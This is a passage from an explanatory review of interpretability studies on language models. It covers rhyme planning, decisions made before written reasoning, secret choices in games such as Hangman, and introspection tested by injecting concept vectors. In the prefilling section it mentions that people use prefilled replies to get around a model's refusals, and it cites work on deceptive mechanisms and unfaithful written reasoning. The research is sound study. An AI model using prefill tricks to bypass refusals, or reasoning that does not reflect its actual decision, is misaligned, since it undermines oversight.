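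Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the two possibilities by using linear probes and activation patching on 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. Probes alone are not enough to conclude that all three models prepare the rhyme at the line break.

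For the patching test, the researchers used pairs of first lines with the same beginning, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line but replaced one position's activations at every layer with those from the "fear" run. The table shows how often the next line then rhymed with the replacement word.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
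|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied much on the information at the line break. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. In those cases, the activation at the line break clearly predicted a later word without causing it. Attention may simply have copied the rhyme there along with other information about the first line.

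Ma and Rui also located the transfer inside Gemma 3 27B by replacing activations one layer at a time. In the lower layers, only replacements at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, those replacements lost most of their effect and replacements at the line break began to change the rhyme, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break.

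These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and at layer 33 the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be due to chance in the sample, and steering gave similar results. The five heads may move only information about a sound. The test counted any word with the right rhyme, so it doesn't show that the model had selected a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

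It is unclear how large a model has to be to prepare for later tokens. Maar and colleagues found weak signs of preparation in models with a billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared lines before and after steering the rhyme to see how soon they diverged. Steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling does in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The Gemma results suggest that size isn't the only factor, since the much larger Llama model made no use of the line break.

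### How far ahead preparation reaches

Couplets are unusual because the first line narrows down a word that comes much later. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, where accuracy fell steadily as the predicted token got further away. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyme word was also about eight tokens from the line break on average, but probes predicted it far better.

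In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared tasks directly by training small models on each one. They used a second network to compress all of a model's activations for the prompt, except those of the top layer, into one of a limited number of codes. They compressed the top-layer vector at each later position in the same way. They calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero if the two are independent.

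For sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information was highest for the first token after the prompt and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the other task, the prompt lists in random order the connections between numbered points in a network, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. Here the mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths, the prompt's activations shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point (8 in the example) than with that of the first (11). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

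Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate points. When a model gave one correct route, its activations also contained information about the other. The activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy when the routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The models solved 92% of the short problems but 60% of the long ones.

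The researchers also trained models to predict several tokens ahead from each position, which directly rewards preparation. This raised accuracy on long paths to 85%, but it did not consistently change how far ahead the information reached across the tasks. Ordinary next-token training was apparently enough to produce preparation when the task required it, consistent with Wu and colleagues' result for the sines.

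These measurements are all correlations, since the study changed no activations. The prompt's activations can share information with a later choice because both depend on the same prompt. The comparison with the decoy reduces this concern for the unused routes, but it doesn't show that the model used what it encoded about them.

### Decisions before the written reasoning

If a model can prepare a rhyme word before it writes the line, it might also choose an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two models that reason in text, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. In each problem, the model received a request and a list of tools, such as callable functions, and had to decide whether to use one. They trained linear probes to predict the decision from activations just before the first reasoning token.

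On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probes scored above 90 for both models on both sets of problems, and above 95 in three of the four cases. The score dropped soon after the reasoning began and returned to nearly 100 by the end of the reasoning. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

High probe scores don't necessarily mean that the model had already computed whether it would call a tool. Whether a tool is needed depends largely on the request and the list of tools, which are both in the prompt. A probe could succeed by detecting that none of the tools fits, just as a person could often guess the outcome from the same prompt.

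To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activation for cases with a tool call and subtracted the average for cases without one. Adding this difference to the model's activations pushes it towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, with each figure based on 100 problems.

| Model | Problems | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
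|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A difference vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. The unmodified model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, the model noted the same problem in its reasoning, but concluded that setting the volume to 100 was the right thing to do. The researchers used two other language models to compare the reasoning written with and without steering, and report that the steered reasoning often justified the changed decision instead of resisting it.

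The steering experiment has a weakness as a test of early decisions. The researchers calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The results therefore show that this direction influences the decision, but not that its value before the first reasoning token does. A better test would change the activations only before the reasoning starts, just as Lindsey and colleagues changed them only at the line break. Li's cache transplants in the order-cancelling test come closer to this, but in that test a model that first reasoned in writing no longer relied on the stored decision.

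Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when a preference becomes stable during a written response. They asked Qwen3 4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict on the last of five lines. At every token before the verdict, they calculated the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if it had to answer there, and took

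δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A preference counted as stable from the point where δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, provided it didn't switch to the other answer before the verdict. A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% for "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options.

With the standard wording, the verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average and the preference was stable 17 tokens earlier. In the other versions of the task, the average lead was between 17 and 31 tokens. When the model was wrong, δ often stabilized in favor of the wrong answer before the model wrote it, so it tracks the answer the model will write rather than the correct one.

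The preference in the standard task became stable only after the model had written about 26 tokens. By then the text may have contained much of what the answer depended on. A stricter version of the experiment, with responses that were easier to score, gave shorter leads.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by steering the activations. Steering shifted δ slightly but rarely reversed it, and didn't reliably change the written answers. The experiment precisely measures when an answer becomes predictable, but it gives little support to the idea that one early activation determines the answer.

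## Whether a model can hold a choice it has not written down

A user tells a language model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The user then asks a few questions about the number, such as whether it is even, and finally asks what it was. The model answers 7. It isn't obvious that the model had chosen 7, or any number, when it wrote "DONE".

The text up to that point contains no number, so a choice could only be in the activations. Making one is also of little use to the model, because a secret number doesn't help it write "DONE", whereas a planned rhyme helps a model choose the words that lead up to it.

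### The Hangman theorem

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can't play games like Hangman properly if it can rely only on the conversation. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in each correct guess wherever it occurs.

Write H for the conversation so far, x for the player's next message and y for the reply. Baldelli and colleagues call an agent "public-only" if the probabilities of its replies depend on nothing but the conversation:

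yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

For each secret s, the rules of the game determine the correct reply, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A good host should have two properties:

- Hidden-state consistency: for some fixed secret s, every reply is the correct one.
- Public underdetermination: until the rules settle the secret, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the host has drawn six blanks and the player guesses "a". "Planet" and "jungle" both fit. If the secret is "planet", the host must write an "a" in the third blank. If it is "jungle", the host must reply that there is no "a". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent gives each reply with the same probability in both and can't be sure of replying correctly. Writing the secret in the conversation would solve this, but the player would see it.

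### A host that always plays "planet"

The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. This is true if somebody else assigns the secret, but in Hangman the host chooses it. An agent that always plays "planet" needs no memory, since its replies depend only on the conversation, and they are always correct for one fixed secret. After it draws six blanks, "jungle" and many other words still fit. This agent has both properties, so the theorem is false under the paper's own definitions.

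The proof establishes that no public-only agent can play correctly for every secret it might have had. The claim in its last step is only that consistency must fail "for some secret". In an appendix, Baldelli and colleagues also note that a model would settle on a single secret for a given prompt if it always picked the most probable token.

The word can differ from game to game. An agent could compute it from the opening exchange H₁, so that s = f(H₁). "Let's play Hangman" might lead to "planet" and "Fancy a game of Hangman?" to "rhythm". A transformer could keep such a word in its activations at the opening positions, which the causal mask prevents from changing as the game continues. If the network computed "planet" there, it could read the word from the same keys and values at every later turn. If a program deleted the cache, recomputing it would restore "planet".

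An agent like this would have a secret word that it hadn't written down, though it would be a rather poor host, since a player who used the same opening twice would get the same word.

### Choices that differ between runs

Two runs of a model with identical text so far can't hold different choices. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes this point with a version of the number game. The program always picks the most probable token until the user asks for the number, then samples the answer at random. One run might end with 3 and another with 7, but the two runs have identical activations until that draw, so the activations can't have held 3 in one run and 7 in the other.

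Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice. The error is possible even without sampling, because a question about the number adds tokens to the text, and the model may arrive at an answer only while processing them.

Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly. The test program wrote "DONE" for the model, along with the answers to five yes-or-no questions. The activations are the same as if the model had written those words itself. At several points, Shkolnikov copied the conversation, asked in the copy which option the model had chosen, and measured the probabilities of the ten possible answers.

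| What the text contained | Later answers |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| The statement that the secret choice is option 8 | About 99.9% of the probability on option 8 |
| A choice sampled from the model and added to the text | Followed that choice in about 99% of branches |

The last two results show that these models can keep to a secret choice once it is in their text, but not that they can hold an unwritten one. The first result is evidence against both a choice that stays the same across runs and one that varies. If the models had settled on option 3 by the time of "DONE" and could report it, option 3 should have received most of the probability. They may still have had a slight early preference that had little effect on the answer.

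The argument about identical runs strictly applies only when the text cannot vary, as when the reply is always "DONE". Choosing among ten numbers takes log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, and sampling a freely worded acknowledgement may use more random bits than that. The wording could then determine the number, so that "Great, I've got one!" goes with 4 and "Okay, ready when you are" goes with 9. The choice would vary from run to run, but only someone with the weights could work it out from the text.

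### How models play in practice

Models could therefore play Hangman from the conversation alone, but the ones Baldelli and colleagues tested mostly didn't. Their program played 50 games per condition with each of four open models, sampling with a little randomness. After four turns, it copied the conversation into branches. In one branch, it asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, it asked whether a particular candidate was the word. The candidates were the revealed word and four others that also fit the conversation. To pass, a model had to answer yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness and the player asked about symptoms.

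The table shows how often each model passed. In the first condition, the program discarded the model's reasoning after every turn. In the second, the model could read all its earlier reasoning. In the third, an extra call to the model rewrote a short private note after each turn.

| Game and model | Conversation only | Reasoning kept | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
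| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Illness, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Illness, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

Both successful methods write the secret where the model can read it and the player can't. This fits the view that the text is the state, provided "the text" includes everything the model receives, not just what the player sees. Four existing memory systems, which store and search earlier messages, passed at most 14% of the Hangman games. They had saved the guesses and the rules, but the secret wasn't in any message.

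The models had favourite words despite their low scores in the first column. When asked to reveal the secret, GPT-OSS 120B very often said "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B often said "python". But these preferences didn't reliably determine their yes-or-no answers. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another branch, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman.

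Baldelli and colleagues also tried three commercial chat services in November 2025. Gemini 3 picked "GALAXY", according to a summary of its reasoning, and drew six blanks. When the player guessed "A", the secret word in the model's new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no "A". Apparently the service hadn't passed the first turn's reasoning on to the second.

When questioned, Gemini 3 wrote that it had no stored word and offered to print a hash of the next one. A hash is a code computed from a word, and it is very hard to work out the word from the code. The player could use the hash at the end to check that the word hadn't changed. However, it wouldn't help the model recover the word, because the model would have to try one word after another until the code matched.

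Whether any trace of "galaxy" survives in such a case depends on how the server handles the cache. If the server recomputes the cache from the visible conversation, only the six blanks are left. If it instead deletes only the entries for the reasoning, the keys and values for the visible reply remain. The model computed these while it could still read "galaxy", so they might contain traces of the word, just as the summaries in Kontonis and colleagues' experiment contained traces of deleted digits. Two runs could then have the same visible text and different secrets. This doesn't contradict the argument about identical runs, because the full texts differed before the deletion.

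### Answers that don't add up

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a secret number without asking the model to reveal it. In separate conversations, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. A host with one number in mind says yes to that number only. If it picks the number at random in each conversation, the chance of a yes to question i is the chance that it picked i, so the ten chances still add up to one:

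P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Most of the 17 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had a sum close to zero because they answered no to every guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge how likely a guess is to be right, and any one guess out of ten is probably wrong. Unlike the Hangman theorem, this result is also evidence against a fixed choice, because a model that always had 7 in mind would say yes to 7.

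The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came closer, with a sum of 1.085, of which 0.605 was on the number 7. With very little randomness in the sampling, the sum was 0.985, with 0.895 on 7, which is about what a fixed choice of 7 would produce. But the near-perfect sum for ten numbers may be luck, because the same model's sum was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had twenty.

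In their second game, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. The contradictions are weaker evidence than they seem that the model had not chosen an object. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the share of games without a contradiction rose only to 27.5%, so most of the contradictions must have other causes.

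Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's secret choice while it answered another model's questions. The model chose one of ten options, and after each turn the researchers asked in a side branch which one it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed from the previous turn in 43% of turns when the options were numbers and 23% when they were things such as animals. This happened without random sampling, so GPT-4o was effectively computing its choice from the whole conversation, f(Hₜ), rather than only from the opening, f(H₁).

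Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as a drifting internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the model may never have held such a belief, since each side question makes it produce an answer on the spot. In Shkolnikov's version of the game, the answers changed similarly when the text contained no secret, but hardly changed when it did.

Training can make the answers steadier. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B with a penalty for departing from the probabilities it gave when first asked. The share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, though nearly all games still had at least one. The penalty trains the model to compute the same choice however much text follows the opening, which it would need to do to keep a secret fixed while hosting a game.

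### What evidence for an unwritten choice would look like

All these tests measure answers, which can't show whether a choice existed before the question. To show that one did, researchers would need to find an activation at "DONE" that predicts and causes the later answer.

Researchers would have to vary the list of options or the wording so that the answers differ, because the activation at "DONE" is the same every time one prompt is repeated. They would then have to show that the activation predicts the answers better than the list alone does. They would also have to take the reading early. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a design for a related problem that takes a suitable precaution, reading activations only at positions before the words that state the answer. In the number game, the reading should also come before the first question, since the replies gradually narrow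 down the number.

To test whether the activation at "DONE" causes the later answers, researchers could replace it with one from a game that ended with a different number and leave everything after it alone. If this changes the secret from 7 to 4, the model should call the number even, say it is below 5, and finally reveal it as 4. A change in only one of these answers would suggest that the activation influences that answer without representing a choice.

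One of Shkolnikov's conditions is a useful control. In it, another player has made the secret choice and the model only relays the answers. If the same activation appears there, it probably reflects a guess about which number people tend to pick.

### Concepts in mind while writing something else

The closest evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They examined several of Anthropic's Claude models with a refinement of the logit lens. Their Jacobian lens first translates the intermediate vector h with a matrix J:

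scores = W · norm(Jh)

W is the unembedding matrix. J for a given layer measures how a small change to the residual stream there affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. The highest-scoring words are therefore those that the vector tends to make the model write, either now or later. This makes the method useful for studying secrets, which the model might write later.

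In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "soccer" highly, and the model named soccer. When the vector for "soccer" was swapped with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. Because the lens reading came immediately before the answer and the swap covered all positions, the result shows how the model reports a choice but not when it makes one.

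Another case is closer to the secret number. Researchers told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They had planted nothing, but they began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had ranked highly at a comma in the prompt, before the reply began.

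To test whether the model could take its answer from the activations of the user's message, the researchers added the vector for another word, such as "lightning", to those activations. In most trials the model then reported the new word. When the word was "lightning", the model didn't mention it elsewhere in the reply. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy such vectors between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

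An unwritten word can be read from the activations early, and a word added to them early can determine a later answer through attention. But adding a word doesn't show that "elephant" reached the answer this way. Removing "elephant" from the prompt's activations and checking whether the answer changes would test this better. "Elephant" may also be just the first word this prompt brings up, although a secret might be no more than that if it is a fixed function of the text.

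The researchers also asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at the same point, then "seven" in higher layers. In the last few layers, the lens showed only the rest of "crookedly".

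The target words almost never appeared when the model had no instruction about a topic. They appeared more often when it was told to ignore the topic, but less often than when it was asked to concentrate on it. Just mentioning the topic sometimes worked almost as well as asking the model to concentrate on it.

The models can evidently keep content active that is unrelated to the words they are writing. The 7 in the arithmetic example follows from the prompt, so it isn't a choice. "Orange" is more like one, since the prompt doesn't name a particular fruit. But "lemon" sometimes appeared too, and "orange" may be only the strongest association with "citrus". If the model had chosen a fruit, it should give the same one when asked after copying the sentence, and replacing "orange" with "lemon" in its activations during the copying should change that answer.

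### How long such content lasts

A model that has chosen a secret number has to keep it through several questions and answers. Gurnee and colleagues measured something similar by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those read so far at any one time. When they all came from a single category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly the whole category after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. When the list moved from animals to colours, the lens stopped showing the animals within a few words.

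If a secret number behaved like the animals, it might stop showing up in the lens after a few questions. The lens reads only one position at a time, though, and the earlier keys and values are still in the cache. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer can fetch earlier content through attention, so it doesn't have to keep that content active at every position in between. A number the model worked out at "DONE" might therefore not show up in the lens during the questions, then reappear when the user asks for it.

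The comparison with people comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In the brain, signals that travel in loops keep this information active. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, write in an invited commentary on the study that such looping activity is "largely absent" from transformers, and they consider this a key difference (Dehaene and Naccache, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

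They mention two things that may reduce it. Successive layers can do some of what successive moments do in a brain, and each written token feeds back into the next step. Neither would keep an unwritten number active through five questions, since the layers start again at each position and the tokens don't contain the number. The model's ability to attend to earlier tokens matters more here. Dehaene and Naccache describe all past tokens as equally available to attention, but this isn't true of models with many local layers, such as Gemma 3.

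They also proposed a test based on experiments in which a person or animal learns that one signal predicts another. According to their theory, learning this requires conscious access when the signals are a second or two apart, but not when there is no gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing the content that the Jacobian lens picks out made the model worse at completing sequences with long gaps but not those with no gap.

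This suggests that such content helps the model connect distant positions. However, "violin" is still in the text when the model has to write "river", so the model can look it up. A test of unwritten choices would have the model choose the first word without writing it down, and would need a way to identify that choice before the last word appeared.

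## Whether a model can detect changes to its own earlier activations

In concept injection, researchers add a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations, so they know what is there when they ask the model about it. When researchers look for a choice the model hasn't written down, they don't know in advance what it chose, or whether it chose anything.

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With h for the residual stream at some layer and position, v for the concept vector and α for the strength, injection means replacing h with

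h′ = h + αv

Suppose researchers add the vector at every position of a user's first message and then stop. The layers above compute their keys and values from h′, and the program stores them in the cache. In a second message, the user asks the model whether it notices anything. The text is the same as in an unaltered run, and the network processes the second message normally, so any difference in the answer must come through the keys and values from the first message. A program without a cache would have to add the vector again each time it reprocessed the first message.

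A changed answer shows that later positions read the altered activations, but not that the model can report on them, because an answer can change without becoming more accurate. Even an accurate report wouldn't show that the model can report on its activations in ordinary use, when nobody has altered them.

### A word the model didn't write

Many services let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. People sometimes use it to get around a model's refusals. Claude models are fairly good at detecting replies that are out of character.

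Lindsey asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, such as "The train arrived precisely on schedule", and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence's tokens, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

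The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with vectors for random other words as a control to test whether the concept had to match the prefilled word. Adding the matching vector after the word, at the positions of the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. This rules out the explanation that the vector simply makes the model speak well of bread. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

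Lindsey interprets this to mean that the model compares the word with what it had been about to say. The model doesn't compute keys and values from the finished prediction at the top of the network, but lower layers could hold an early version of it. Consistent with this, injection in Opus 4.1 worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway up.

A simpler explanation is that the model judged from scratch whether "bread" suits the sentence about the train, without consulting any earlier prediction. Adding the vector makes the stored activations for that sentence partly about bread, so the model would find the word more fitting than before. The copying test shows that the model could still read the words, but not that their meaning was unchanged. Under either explanation, later positions used the earlier activations as well as the text.

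G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, later tested open models with a less artificial change. They replaced the keys and values of the user's message with those from another real prompt. Real text had produced all the vectors, although no single text would have produced that combination. The swap could make a model start or stop judging a reply to be prefilled.

### Asking about the injection directly

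In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" into its activations in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Adding a concept vector tends to make a model talk about that concept, which explains why the model names the concept but not why it first answers yes. The vector might make it claim a detection only because that answer lets it mention the concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

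The vector stayed on while the model wrote its answer, however, so this experiment doesn't show that the model can detect a change at earlier positions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the question. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which has 64 layers, and each trial had four steps:

1. The program adds the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the first message, which explains the experiment, and a fixed reply.
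2. It removes the vector but keeps the keys and values.
3. It adds a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought, followed by the words "The answer is".
4. It reads off the probability that the next token is "yes".

The model writes nothing during the trial, so it can't infer the injection from its own odd output. The table shows the probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts, when the first message also contained one of several documents. The last two rows come from *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about an earlier version of the study.

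| Document in the first message | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Explanation of how information flows in a transformer | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| Meaningless Latin text of the same length | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Poetic text about what stands out in the mind | 46.9% | 30.2% |

The explanation summarises Janus's argument that the architecture permits access to earlier states, and it includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. In the runs without an injection, the explanation raised the probability of a yes by only 0.6 points, which suggests that it did little to make the model say yes regardless of whether there was an injection.

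With the poetic document, the injection made "yes" less likely. The stored activations clearly affected the answer, but they made it less accurate.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document. They scored each prompt by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%. The accurate description with the explanatory document scored about 70%. The highest score, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with the meaningless Latin document. That question is easier because a model in which "love" is unusually active can truthfully answer yes without detecting that anyone put it there. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as the accurate description, so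 the model probably can't tell what kind of change took place.

### Uncertain answers and random vectors

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions after the same injections, to check whether an injection might push every answer towards "yes". With the accurate description, answers to factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, shifted by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by at most 8 points.

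Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The correct answer to all four is no. With some documents, this probability shifted more on these questions than on the question about injection, but the question about injection had the larger shift, 39.1 points, with the explanatory document. Injection seems to affect answers the model is unsure of, so part of the main result may have nothing to do with detecting an injection.

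Averaged over 16 of the prompts, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. This doesn't resolve the question about the snakes, since a meaningful direction could also unsettle uncertain answers more than noise does.

### Which concept it was

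Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so a model that merely tended to say "love" after a love injection wouldn't get the right number. They read the answer with the logit lens at layer 62, because the signal weakened in the last two layers.

If all nine concepts are equally likely, perfect identification conveys log₂9, or about 3.17 bits. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The accurate description with the explanatory document reached 1.05 bits.

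High hit rates can be misleading here, because the model favoured some answers whatever the injection. These are the figures for the accurate description with the explanatory document:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

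The model identified "love" correctly much less often than "programming", but the result for "love" is better evidence in one respect, because injecting it made the model about eight times as likely to answer "love" as it was on average. Injecting "bread" did not change how often the model answered "bread", and the model answered "death" less often when "death" was injected.

The overall result still requires information about the concept to get from the first message to the answer through the cache. It is less clear how much of this result counts as a report. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as such. When the model reads "love" in the list, attention might match it with a trace of love in the first message, as it would match two mentions of a word. Pearson-Vogel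 and colleagues accept this limit. The prompt that led to the best identification of the concept also did no better than chance on the yes-or-no question. According to vgel and colleagues, the model couldn't name the concept at all without a list to choose from.

The logit lens showed a stronger signal inside the network than in its output. The probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, well after the layers with the injection. With the explanatory document, it approached 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The drop may occur because training taught the model to deny such abilities, or because the last layers default to "no" when a question is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

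### Other models

Results from larger models differ so much that it's hard to generalise from any one of them. Qwen2.5 72B behaved roughly like the 32B model. With the accurate description, its score rose from 55% without a document to 88.6% with the explanation, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Llama's score fell mostly because, with the document, it answered yes in 97% of the runs without an injection. The prompt may be part of the reason. It stated that half of the trials were controls, but also that a concept "has been injected into this message", which was false in the control runs. A model that treated the second statement as true would always answer yes. The score also implies that injection lowered the probability of "yes" to roughly 73%, so the answer depended on the stored activations but in the wrong direction, as with the poetic document.

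One independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's direct question on Llama 3.1 405B failed. In 400 trials with an injection, the model never gave a coherent answer that both detected the injection and named the concept. At low strengths it wrote normally but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in garbled text. The attempt tested only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, and used a version of the model with weights rounded to eight bits.

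The study probably also tested the wrong layers. Most trials used layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way up, as in Lindsey's experiment, and the others used layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model with 821 concepts at layers 20 to 90. Among coherent answers, the model reported an injection 31.7% of the time when the vector was added at layer 30, but only 4.3% at layer 70. It reported none in 50 trials without an injection. So the ability isn't limited to Claude, though the best layer differs between models.

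Qwen3 235B detected injections more often, up to 53.9% of the time at layer 30. In another test, Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before this model answered. It detected injections about as often as before, so the signal must have reached the answer through the cache. But when the vector had been added at layer 50 or above, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. In the original experiment, it seems to have named many concepts correctly because the vector was still being added while it wrote.

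### What a detection could consist of

When Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 75% of cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess.

The same model also answered yes to questions where that made no sense. With an injection at layer 30, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the question about its own activations than to either of these. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes" in this kind of prompt.

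*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also found that yes-or-no detection partly reflects a general shift towards answering "yes". Asking the model where the change is makes a better test, because a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help it identify the right place. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a vector at one of ten labelled positions in a prompt, or at none, and took the model's first token as its answer. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

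| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
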